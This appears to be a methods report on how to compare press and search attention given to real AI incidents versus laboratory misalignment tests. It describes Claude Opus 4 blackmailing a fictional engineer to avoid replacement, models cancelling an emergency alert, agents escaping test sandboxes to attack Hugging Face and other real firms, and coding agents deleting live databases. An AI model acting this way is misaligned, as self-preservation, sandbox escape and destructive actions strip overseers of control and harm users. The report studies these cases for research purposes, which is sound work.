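# Comparing media and search attention to AI incidents and laboratory misalignment studies

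## The question and the case that raised it

Developers of large language models and outside researchers test the models by placing them in invented situations and recording what they do. In some tests, models have lied, cheated or made threats. AI systems have also harmed their users and other companies' computers outside of tests. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether test results or real-world harm draws more attention from the press, the public and legislators. If only real-world harm draws attention, publishing alarming test results does little for policy, and governments will tend to act late.

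Some commentators think real harm gets people to take AI risks seriously when warnings do not. Branch (2026) wrote *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* at the end of July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that researchers had warned for years that AI systems could carry out such attacks, but that their warnings seldom got beyond technical reports and safety evaluations, and policymakers treated the matter as a future concern. Similarly, *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, ends with the hope that a real event will get the public and decision-makers to take the issue seriously after years of warnings had produced little regulation. This hope is not evidence of how the public responded.

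People in this camp can also point to how easily a critic can dismiss a test. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* covers a 2026 American television interview with David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks said that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reworked their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild".

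The behaviour Sacks had in mind is the other camp's best example. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened in a test to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Nobody was harmed, since the engineer was fictional, but the story made news around the world, from Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) the next morning to Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* in Israel. Sacks was still arguing about it on air a year later.

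The attention seems to have been deliberate. In a remark that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reposted, a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Branch quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the Hugging Face break-in in similar terms, as "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". The two camps may therefore agree that people respond to what they feel viscerally, and disagree only about whether a test can produce that feeling.

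A gloomier possibility is that neither type of event has much effect. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response to the warning signs so far as "a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly because so many of the signs came from contrived laboratory scenarios. But their list also includes chatbots that fed the delusions of vulnerable users, which happened outside the laboratory. They also doubt that a bigger shock would prompt a better response, because the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research.

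All of these are impressions. Nobody seems to have published a head-to-head count.

### The blackmail test

The primary source is the Claude 4 system card, the testing report Anthropic released with the model. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the switch was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

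Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The only rate Anthropic gave, 84% of rollouts (single runs through the scenario), applies when the emails say that the new system shares the model's values and is more capable. The model resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

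The 84% is the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in a scenario that left it only blackmail or acceptance. Anthropic found that the model strongly preferred to plead for its continued existence by ethical means, such as emailing key decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the researchers designed the scenario so that no such plea could improve the model's odds. The figure does not estimate how often a Claude model working in an office would blackmail someone, and Anthropic did not present it that way. The company judged that the model acts in seriously misaligned ways (against its developer's intentions) mainly when a scenario threatens its operation and primes it to think about self-preservation, that this behavior is difficult to elicit, and that Anthropic's findings as a whole did not amount to a major new risk.

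Anthropic's chief executive was also fairly careful on this point, though he dramatized the scenario. In an op-ed that OODA Loop excerpted, he retold it with the reader in the engineer's place and added, "This scenario isn't fiction." Two sentences later he complained of "misleading headlines", because the model had not done this in the real world, and compared the test to putting an aeroplane in a wind tunnel.

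### The study of 16 models

In June 2025 Anthropic followed up with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. An agentic model acts through tools such as an email account, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, 96%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 80%. She also gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, but it is the lowest only among the five models in Anthropic's summary chart. Each rate in that chart comes from 100 runs.

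The 96% and the 84% are both rates for Claude Opus 4, but they come from different set-ups, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise. According to Willison, in the initial experiments in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model oversaw all the email of a fictional company named Summit Bridge. In the main blackmail scenario, the company planned to shut the model down and replace it with one less aligned with its values. In some versions, the researchers also gave the model the explicit goal of serving American interests.

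In a second, more severe scenario, the executive about to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Of the ten models Anthropic charted, seven cancelled it in more than half of their runs. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek-R1, 65% for Claude Opus 4 and 7% for GPT-4.5 Preview. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". If severity alone determined how much attention a result gets, the simulated killing should have drawn more than the simulated blackmail, which could be tested by counting news stories and searches.

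Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their experimental design forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", where a real workplace would usually offer something in between. They had also placed all the important facts right next to each other, which may have produced what they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that finds an affair and a shutdown notice in the same few emails may be inclined to use both. They knew of no case of this behaviour in real deployments of their own or anyone else's models.

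Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real than in runs where it called the situation a test. If the scenario's artificiality had caused the blackmail, one would expect the opposite. The result is still only weak evidence about behaviour in real offices, because all the runs took place in the same artificial office.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree less about the design of the experiment than the tone of his interview suggests. He said that the set-up made blackmail the only logical result, and Anthropic said that it had closed off the alternatives on purpose. They disagree about how much of the behavior came from the model itself. Sacks holds that the model was following instructions and that no scheming took place.

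### Anthropic's explanation of 2026

Anthropic returned to that issue in May 2026 with *Teaching Claude why*, which weighs two explanations for the blackmail. The later stage of training, in which a developer shapes a model's conduct, might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Or the tendency might have come from the earlier stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text, and the later stage had failed to remove it. The researchers now think the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for a chatbot but was not enough for an agent. As a check, they ran a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.

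*Teaching Claude why* does not specify what in the text was to blame. A news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes the company as pointing to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." On this account, the prompt brought out a tendency that was already there. That is more than Sacks concedes, but much less than a machine having plans of its own. Publicising such tests also produces text that later models may learn from. According to the Claude 4 system card, early versions of Claude Opus 4 claimed some goals that came from published transcripts of earlier misalignment research, which had ended up in the training data.

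Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning no blackmail. Its researchers caution that training a model on situations much like the test can reduce blackmail there without improving behaviour elsewhere. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on material unlike the test, such as conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. Anthropic still acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that a model would take catastrophic action on its own.

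The story has kept circulating after the behaviour stopped. By the time Sacks went on air, the model in the headlines was several generations old.

### Three types of event and four kinds of attention

In this report, a laboratory result is misbehaviour by a model in a scenario that researchers built, with no effect outside the test. A real incident is an event in which an AI system affected people, property or computer systems outside any test, as when chatbots fed users' delusions. A mixed case is an event that began inside a test and reached real people or systems.

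The third type is necessary for mixed cases such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how the company prompted the model to pursue advanced exploitation, and how the model reached the internet through a flaw in the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which stored solutions to the test. Branch adds that OpenAI had left safeguards off on purpose. The episode was as staged as the blackmail test until the model escaped and attacked a real company. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, told reporters that the attack had caused real damage with no human involved. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the companies' account was "very good storytelling", which suggests that people can suspect staging even when an incident does harm outside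 the laboratory.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) introduces a series of company announcements, made in the months after the attack, about further cases in which AI systems appeared to evade human instructions. The coding of such borderline events could change the result of the comparison, because counting them all as real incidents would add some of the biggest stories of 2026 to that side.

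"Attention" also needs to be divided into four measures. News volume is the number of articles the press publishes about an event, or their share of all articles monitored. Search interest is how often people search for the event, relative to all searches in the same place and period. Spread is the number of accounts that post, share or view material about the event on social media. A legislative mention is any reference to the event in a debate, hearing, bill, official letter or report of a legislature.

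Legislative mentions and searches can diverge, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down powerful AI systems within days of OpenAI's announcement. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the attack "loomed large" over a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, some eleven weeks after it happened. Legislative mentions must have jumped that day. Searches need not have risen, because someone who had read about the attack in July had little reason to look it up again in September. The blackmail test could easily show the opposite pattern. People enjoy passing on a story about a threat over an affair, but a committee would have no victim to call as a witness and no damage to assign responsibility for.

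Comparing the two famous cases would not settle much, either. They are fourteen months apart and involve different companies, and one has a more dramatic story. Any of these differences could explain a gap in attention that has nothing to do with whether the harm was real. A narrower question can be answered: among incidents and laboratory studies of similar kind and date, which type draws more media attention, which draws more search attention, and for how long?

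## Choosing the events and sorting them

In a fair comparison, the researcher lists the events before looking at any attention data. The blackmail test and the Hugging Face attack come to mind first because they were famous. A researcher who starts with them is selecting events by the attention they received, which is what the study is supposed to measure, and can show only that both types of event sometimes draw a lot of attention.

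Comparing the most famous laboratory result with the most famous real incident has another flaw. The top event in a large group tends to draw more attention than the top event in a small one, even if typical events in the two groups draw equal attention, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. If developers publish hundreds of alarming test findings for every few dozen incidents that come to light, a laboratory result may draw the most attention for that reason alone.

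The researcher fixes the period, the sources and the rule for including events before choosing any. The list might include every event disclosed between 1 April 2025 and 31 July 2026 that appears in a named database or a named set of testing reports. If that yields too many events, the researcher takes a random sample. Two people then code each event separately, using documents that describe what happened and without seeing any article counts. They save a dated copy of the list before anyone collects attention data, because the databases keep changing. Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that merging duplicate entries can change totals even when no new incident has occurred.

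### Three databases of real incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that human editors maintain. Its guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and a harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count.

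*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The database therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

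The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated events.

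Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, but this doesn't show that it covers six times as many incidents as the AIID. When they searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases were left. The duplicates probably arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to file later ones as a separate event. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, which is a good reason to begin the list after that date.

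*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds a third dataset from a much larger body of news, including 674 million articles from the web archive Common Crawl and nearly three million negative stories about AI from a Chinese commercial provider. An article counts as an incident report only if it identifies a central actor, an AI system, a type of incident and either a time or a place. RiskNet is useful for Chinese-language events that the AIID misses, but its news sources run only to the end of 2025. It also draws on some 340,000 trending topics from platforms such as Weibo and Douyin, so it selects events partly because they attracted attention. Because RiskNet includes the AIID's reports, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

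The AIID is probably the best starting list for this comparison, since an editor has already grouped the reports on each event under one record. The OECD monitor can then supply candidate events that the AIID's contributors missed.

### Real incidents that never reach a database

All three databases are built mainly from news, so they rarely include a real incident that no journalist covered. A researcher who takes incidents from these databases and then counts news articles will find that nearly every real incident got some coverage, but this finding is circular because incidents rarely enter the databases without coverage.

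Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six stages, and incidents drop out at each of them:

- Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Slow harm spread thinly over many people is easy to miss, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes.
- Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. A person whose loan application fails may never learn that a model made the decision.
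- Recording: a record has to exist and survive. An incident drops out here if the only evidence was a chat that the user deleted.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who reports it. Companies may prefer to keep quiet, and governments suppress some terrorism-related cases for national security.
- Capture: the database has to pick up the report. A story in a small local newspaper in a language that no contributor reads will probably fail here.
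- Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. The AIID turns away service outages without a documented harmful consequence, however many users they affect.

The losses at each stage compound. Suppose that one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage and another kind has a 50% chance. About 26% of the first kind reach the database, but less than 2% of the second, so the database overstates how common the first kind is relative to the second by a factor of about 17. According to Mengesha and colleagues, acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through. One of their examples is a chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. These traits are also likely to raise news volume and spread, so the real incidents in a database probably draw much more attention than real incidents in general.

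Official registers can't fill the gap yet. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and very severe events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would help.

### Drawing up the laboratory results

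Laboratory results have no comparable database. A researcher can instead choose a set of developers and testing organisations and list every finding of misbehaviour in the system cards and papers they published during the period. This requires reading each document in full, to avoid picking only the famous cases again. For example, the system card with the blackmail test also disclosed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 readily planned terrorist attacks when prompted, as HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) noted. Anthropic counted such compliance among its most concerning findings.

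Companies on this side choose what to test and what to publish, which can make the record uneven. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 24 of them from public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. A company that publishes more detail gives a catalogue more to collect, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

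The same catalogue gives a reason not to code every system-card finding as a laboratory result. Its compilers believe that most of the 24 public cases occurred during real use, probably much of it inside the companies. They excluded tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which rules out the blackmail test. But they kept 18 cases from their own capability tests, in which the agents misbehaved although no one had tried to make them.

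A list built from system cards also includes findings that no newspaper mentioned, while a list built from news databases leaves out incidents that got no coverage. This difference could produce a large false result. Suppose the press covers one in ten laboratory results and one in ten real incidents, and publishes 50 articles about each one it covers. The laboratory list would then average five articles per event and the incident list 50, although the press had treated the two types alike. The simplest correction is to compare only events from both lists that got at least one article, and to report separately the share of laboratory results that got none. The researcher can't calculate that share for real incidents without a source that doesn't depend on the press.

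### Why the databases' own labels will not do

In principle, the AIID separates the two types. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a second category, the "issue", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. It gives the example of research in which slight changes to street signs fooled an algorithm, which did not count as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. By default, the current guide also excludes errors that occur in testing and have no consequences outside it.

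In practice the AI Incident Database (AIID) contains both incidents and tests. It stores HuffPost's article on the blackmail test as report number 5267. A report in the AIID is only a source document, and under the guide's rules a test without outside effects should normally count as an issue, but a researcher who treated every report as an incident would include this article. Some tests have their own incident records. Incident 734, listed on the database's *Anthropic* page, is an audit in which the company NewsGuard put 570 prompts to ten chatbots and found that they repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their answers. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, and three of the 12 matches for 2025 were safety tests.

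The OECD's hazard label looks more promising, and its monitor applies the label to some laboratory results. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* treats the blackmail test as a hazard because no direct harm had occurred. *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* gives the same label to simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating. But the first entry combines the blackmail test with a separate experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, so its articles can't be assigned to either. It also lists workers as the affected group and psychological harm as one of the harm types, though the blackmailed engineer was fictional.

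The hazard category is also much broader than laboratory results, since it includes any event that could plausibly lead to harm. A more serious problem for this comparison is that the label partly depends on news coverage. A language model classifies the event, then classifies each article about it, and the event gets the most common label among the articles. If most journalists described a test as though someone had been hurt, the test could be labeled an incident. The researcher would then be using press coverage both to sort the events and to measure the attention they received.

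The better course is to use the databases to find events, ignore their labels, and code each event by hand from the most direct documents available.

### Ten events, dated and coded

The three types of event differ in whether they had any effect outside a test and, if they did, whether they began inside one. A developer's training run counts as a test here. The sorting starts with effects, following *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which defines incidents by their effects.

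Each event also needs a date of occurrence and a date of disclosure, because the press and the public can only respond once they know about it. When a company disclosed its own event, the AIID often gives only one date, which the table below treats as the date of disclosure.

| Event | When it happened | Disclosed | Harm outside a test | Company | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of Claude for influence operations and fraud | Detected March 2025 | 23 April 2025 | Over 100 social media bots run for clients; recruitment fraud | Anthropic | Real incident |
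| Blackmail test | Before release in May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None | Anthropic | Laboratory result |
| Study of 16 models | By June 2025 | June 2025 | None | Anthropic, testing several developers' models | Laboratory result |
| Replit database deletion | July 2025 | July 2025 | Customer's live database deleted | Replit | Real incident |
| Espionage with Claude Code | By November 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Intrusions across about 30 targets | Anthropic | Real incident |
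| Attack on a Matplotlib maintainer | February 2026 | February 2026 | Hostile post about a named volunteer | Anonymous operator | Real incident |
| Claude Mythos Preview's sandbox escape | By April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Details of the exploit posted on public websites | Anthropic | Mixed case |
| PocketOS database deletion | April 2026 | By 27 April 2026 | Database and backups lost; 30-hour outage | Cursor, using an Anthropic model | Real incident |
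| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026; attributed to OpenAI 21 July | Credentials and internal datasets accessed | OpenAI | Mixed case |
| Breaches of three organisations | Before 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Systems entered, credentials taken | Anthropic | Mixed case |

Most of the real incidents are easy to classify. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite the customer's instruction to change nothing. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent misinterpreted a routine task and wiped out a rental-management platform's data. The Matplotlib agent wrote its attack after a volunteer maintainer of that software library rejected its code. In the two misuse cases, people directed Claude against others. Anthropic attributed the espionage case to a Chinese state-linked group, which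 it said had automated 80–90% of its intrusions. A researcher studying only what AI systems do of their own accord should exclude both misuse cases, but must decide this before seeing any counts.

The sandbox escape is a borderline mixed case. Anthropic's researchers had told Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a secured test environment and contact one of them, and it did. It then posted information about the breach on several public websites without being asked. The harm was slight and perhaps only potential, and a stricter coder might classify the whole episode as a laboratory result.

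Anthropic's three breaches could be counted as one event or three. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched that of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Over four runs, it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was taken down about an hour later. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the host was real, according to the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID gives each breach its own record, while the OECD covers all three in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*. One entry makes more sense for measuring attention, because Anthropic announced the breaches together and most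 articles will have covered them together.

Some events in the table are not independent of each other. The OpenAI case prompted the review in which Anthropic found these breaches. The AIID's record of the April sandbox escape has a higher number than its record of the July Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the editors added the escape only after the attack had made such escapes newsworthy. One widely covered event can lead people to discover others or add them to the databases, which increases the number of events on its side of the comparison.

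The same two questions determine how to code the 2026 event in which AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It is a mixed case if a developer was testing or training the agents at the time, and a real incident if a customer was using them for work.

### The Hugging Face attack coded each way

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of the company's processing machines to run the attacker's code. The agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets. The company recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out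 the attack but didn't know which language model powered it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the episode as a security incident "during model evaluation".

There are good reasons to call the attack a real incident. A company lost control of its credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, and the AI Incident Database records it as an incident. But the attack also grew out of a test that OpenAI had staged, and much of the interest in the story may come from a model escaping from its makers. Journalists could have covered it because of the harm, the test or the combination. Putting the attack in either group would assume an answer to a question that the comparison is supposed to investigate.

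The editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), the Japanese version of the record, dates the attack and OpenAI's statement separately, which allows a small additional check. From 16 to 21 July, readers knew of a real break-in by unidentified AI agents. After that, they knew the agents had come from a test at OpenAI. News volume and search interest in those first five days are therefore closer to the response to a real incident alone, though the later rise would also reflect OpenAI's fame and any new details. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July. Because of the monitor's four-day limit, earlier articles are probably in another entry, and a researcher would have to combine the two by hand.

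The analysis should then run three times: with the mixed cases left out, with all of them coded as real incidents, and with all of them coded as laboratory results. The table has five real incidents, two laboratory results and three mixed cases, so the choice matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each real incident got 10 articles, each laboratory result 20 and each mixed case 60:

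| Treatment of mixed cases | Average per real incident | Average per laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 20 |
| Coded as real incidents | 29 | 20 |
| Coded as laboratory results | 10 | 44 |

Real incidents draw more attention than laboratory studies in the second run and less in the other two. If the actual data showed the same pattern, the finding would be that mixed cases draw the most attention and that the order of real incidents and laboratory studies is uncertain. Another useful run would reclassify only the Hugging Face attack and leave out the other mixed cases, because a single very large event can determine the average of so few events.

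### Matching laboratory results with real incidents

Incidents and studies on even a well-drawn list will differ in other ways, so the researcher should also form matched pairs. The two events in a pair should have disclosure dates within about 60 days of each other, involve the same company or one of similar prominence, and concern similar behaviour. It helps if the same sort of party disclosed both, because a company's launch-day report reaches journalists by a different route from a victim's complaint. Two events should not be paired if one led to the disclosure of the other.

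Severity is harder to match, since real damage is part of what separates incidents from laboratory studies. Researchers can at least match events on how striking the stories are. Raters unfamiliar with the coverage could score one-sentence summaries that leave out whether the event happened in a test. A story involving an affair and a threat would presumably score high whether or not it happened in a test.

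The blackmail test shows how the criteria can conflict. Its closest match in the table on date and company is the misuse report, which Anthropic published 29 days earlier. But that report concerned people using Claude to do harm, and Anthropic couldn't confirm in every case what they went on to do. The closest match on subject is the Matplotlib case, in which an AI agent actually attacked the reputation of a person who stood in its way. But that case happened about nine months after the test and involved an anonymous operator instead of a famous company. It would be sensible to use both pairs and report them separately.

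The Replit and PocketOS deletions can serve as a check on the second pair, the blackmail test and the Matplotlib attack. In both deletions, a coding agent destroyed a company's data, and they too happened about nine months apart. Since the harm was real in both cases, any difference in attention must have another cause, such as the fame of the customer or the novelty of the first case. If that difference is as large as the one within the second pair, the second pair is weak evidence for either camp.

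## Counting news coverage

Once the list of events is fixed, the researcher can search a news archive for articles about each one. The archive returns a count in seconds, but that count depends on which outlets the archive covers, how the researcher words the search, and how many results are copies of one another. Any of these can bias the comparison towards laboratory results or towards real incidents.

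### Choosing a news source

GDELT is a free project that monitors online news around the world. A researcher searches it by keyword and gets links to matching articles and basic details about them, but not their text. Media Cloud, an academic platform, keeps lists of news outlets by country, so the researcher can check which outlets a search covers before running it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used both. They asked GDELT for English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and kept only those from outlets on a Media Cloud list of 1,064 news sites. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, took nearly the same steps on a larger scale and ended up with articles from 27 countries. Both studies lost most of their articles on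 the way:

| Articles remaining | Six-country study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Links from GDELT | 921,057 | 1,218,058 |
| From outlets on the Media Cloud list | 178,172 | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a usable rating of political bias | Step not used | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 31,252 | 42,853 |
| Describing a negative effect of AI | 12,385 | 16,312 |

In both studies, about four in five of GDELT's links came from sites that were not on the list. These included press-release services, so a raw GDELT count would include companies' own announcements as press coverage. The researchers wanted to exclude corporate and technical blogs, but the filter can also leave out specialist sites, which are often the first to cover an AI event.

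Most of the remaining articles then dropped out because they were behind a paywall or no longer existed. Missing articles are less of a problem for counting links than for checking what the articles are about. If subscription newspapers cover laboratory results more than free sites do, a count of the downloadable articles will understate coverage of those results. Saving the text of articles soon after publication helps, since many links will be dead a year later.

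Event Registry, which supplies the OECD's incident monitor, saves work because it has already grouped the articles by event. The OECD's figures for its coverage differ. The current methodology gives 150,000 articles a day, while an earlier description gives 150,000 sources and over a million stories a day. The smaller figure may cover only English, since the OECD's technical note *Event Registry data* mentions over 150,000 English articles a day. Querying Event Registry directly is better than counting the articles in the OECD's monitor, because the monitor's four-day limit would cut off most of the coverage of a slow story, and the OECD takes only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".

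Common Crawl, the free web archive that supplied much of RiskNet's data, also publishes a separate collection of news pages. Anyone can download the same files and repeat a count exactly, which is hard to do with a live search service. But the researcher has to build the search index, and many publishers now block Common Crawl's crawler. If an outlet blocked it between 2025 and 2026, the count would show a drop in that outlet's AI coverage even if it had published just as much.

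Paid archives such as Factiva and Nexis license the full text of newspapers, including many behind paywalls, and often record the page on which a story ran. Their licences usually restrict bulk downloads, and their coverage of web-only outlets is patchy. It is sensible to count each event in both a broad free source and a paid archive with a fixed list of outlets. If the two counts rank the events differently, the ranking depends on the source.

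### Writing and testing the query

A search can return articles about something else, and it can miss articles about the event. Precision measures the first error and recall the second:

precision = relevant hits ÷ all hits

recall = relevant hits ÷ all relevant articles, including those the search missed

Improving a search's precision usually worsens its recall, and vice versa. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for incidents that affected workers. He used seven search terms and sorted the results by hand, which left 57 labour-related incidents. The term "scheduling" matched six incidents, all labour-related, so its precision was 100%, but its recall was only 11%. "Hiring" matched 21 of the 57, along with 23 incidents that weren't labour-related, so its recall was 37% and its precision 48%. These recall figures are too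 high, because the 57 include only incidents that at least one of his terms found.

To measure the precision of a news search, two people can read the same random sample of perhaps 100 hits and each judge which ones are about the event. They need a rule for passing mentions. The simplest is to count an article only if the event is its main subject, and to record passing mentions separately. An article about the September Senate hearing that mentions the Hugging Face attack in one sentence shows a different kind of attention from a report on the attack itself.

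Recall is harder to measure because the researcher can't see what the search missed. One method is to collect articles about the event another way, such as by reading everything a few outlets published about AI that week, and check how many of them the search finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, recall is about 80%. The number of relevant articles is then roughly the number of hits multiplied by precision and divided by recall. This correction matters most when recall differs between the events being compared. If a laboratory result and a real incident received equal coverage, a search that finds 80% of the articles about the first and 50% of those about the second would return 60% more relevant articles about the laboratory result.

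A supplier's published accuracy figures can't replace this check. The model that Event Registry used to detect AI incidents before November 2024 had 89% precision and 90% recall, according to the OECD. But 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, and incidents are much rarer in the news. The OECD now analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and finds around 10 incidents or hazards among them (the same page also gives a figure of 30). A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would have a precision of about 98% on the test examples. On a day with 10 incidents among 1,000 events, it would catch nine and wrongly flag about 50, so its precision would be about 15%.

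Researchers can use language models to classify more articles than people could read, provided that people check a sample of the results. Allaham and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether articles described an effect of AI and compared its answers with their own labels for 300 articles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 out of 1. Deciding whether an article is about one particular event should be easier.

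### Three searches that go wrong in different ways

For the blackmail test, the obvious search is for articles that contain both "Claude" and "blackmail". Few articles would have matched before 22 May 2025, so almost every hit in the first days should be relevant. Precision then falls as the search picks up other stories, including coverage of the June study of 16 models, the later simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's 2026 explanation.

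The search also misses articles, especially if it covers only headlines. Semafor's headline, "Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations", doesn't include the word "Claude". HuffPost's "Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers" names neither the model nor its developer. A better search would cover the full text and accept "Anthropic" as well as "Claude", "extort" as well as "blackmail", and translations of these words.

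A search for "Hugging Face" has the opposite problem. It should find nearly every English article about the July 2026 attack, but it will also find unrelated ones, because the company's name appears whenever a developer posts a model on its site and "hugging face" is the name of an emoji. Adding "attack" or "breach" removes many of the unrelated articles but leaves stories about malicious files that outsiders have uploaded to the site. Adding "OpenAI" would remove many of those stories too, but also most of the coverage from before OpenAI's statement of 21 July. The researcher needs that earlier coverage to see the response to the break-in alone.

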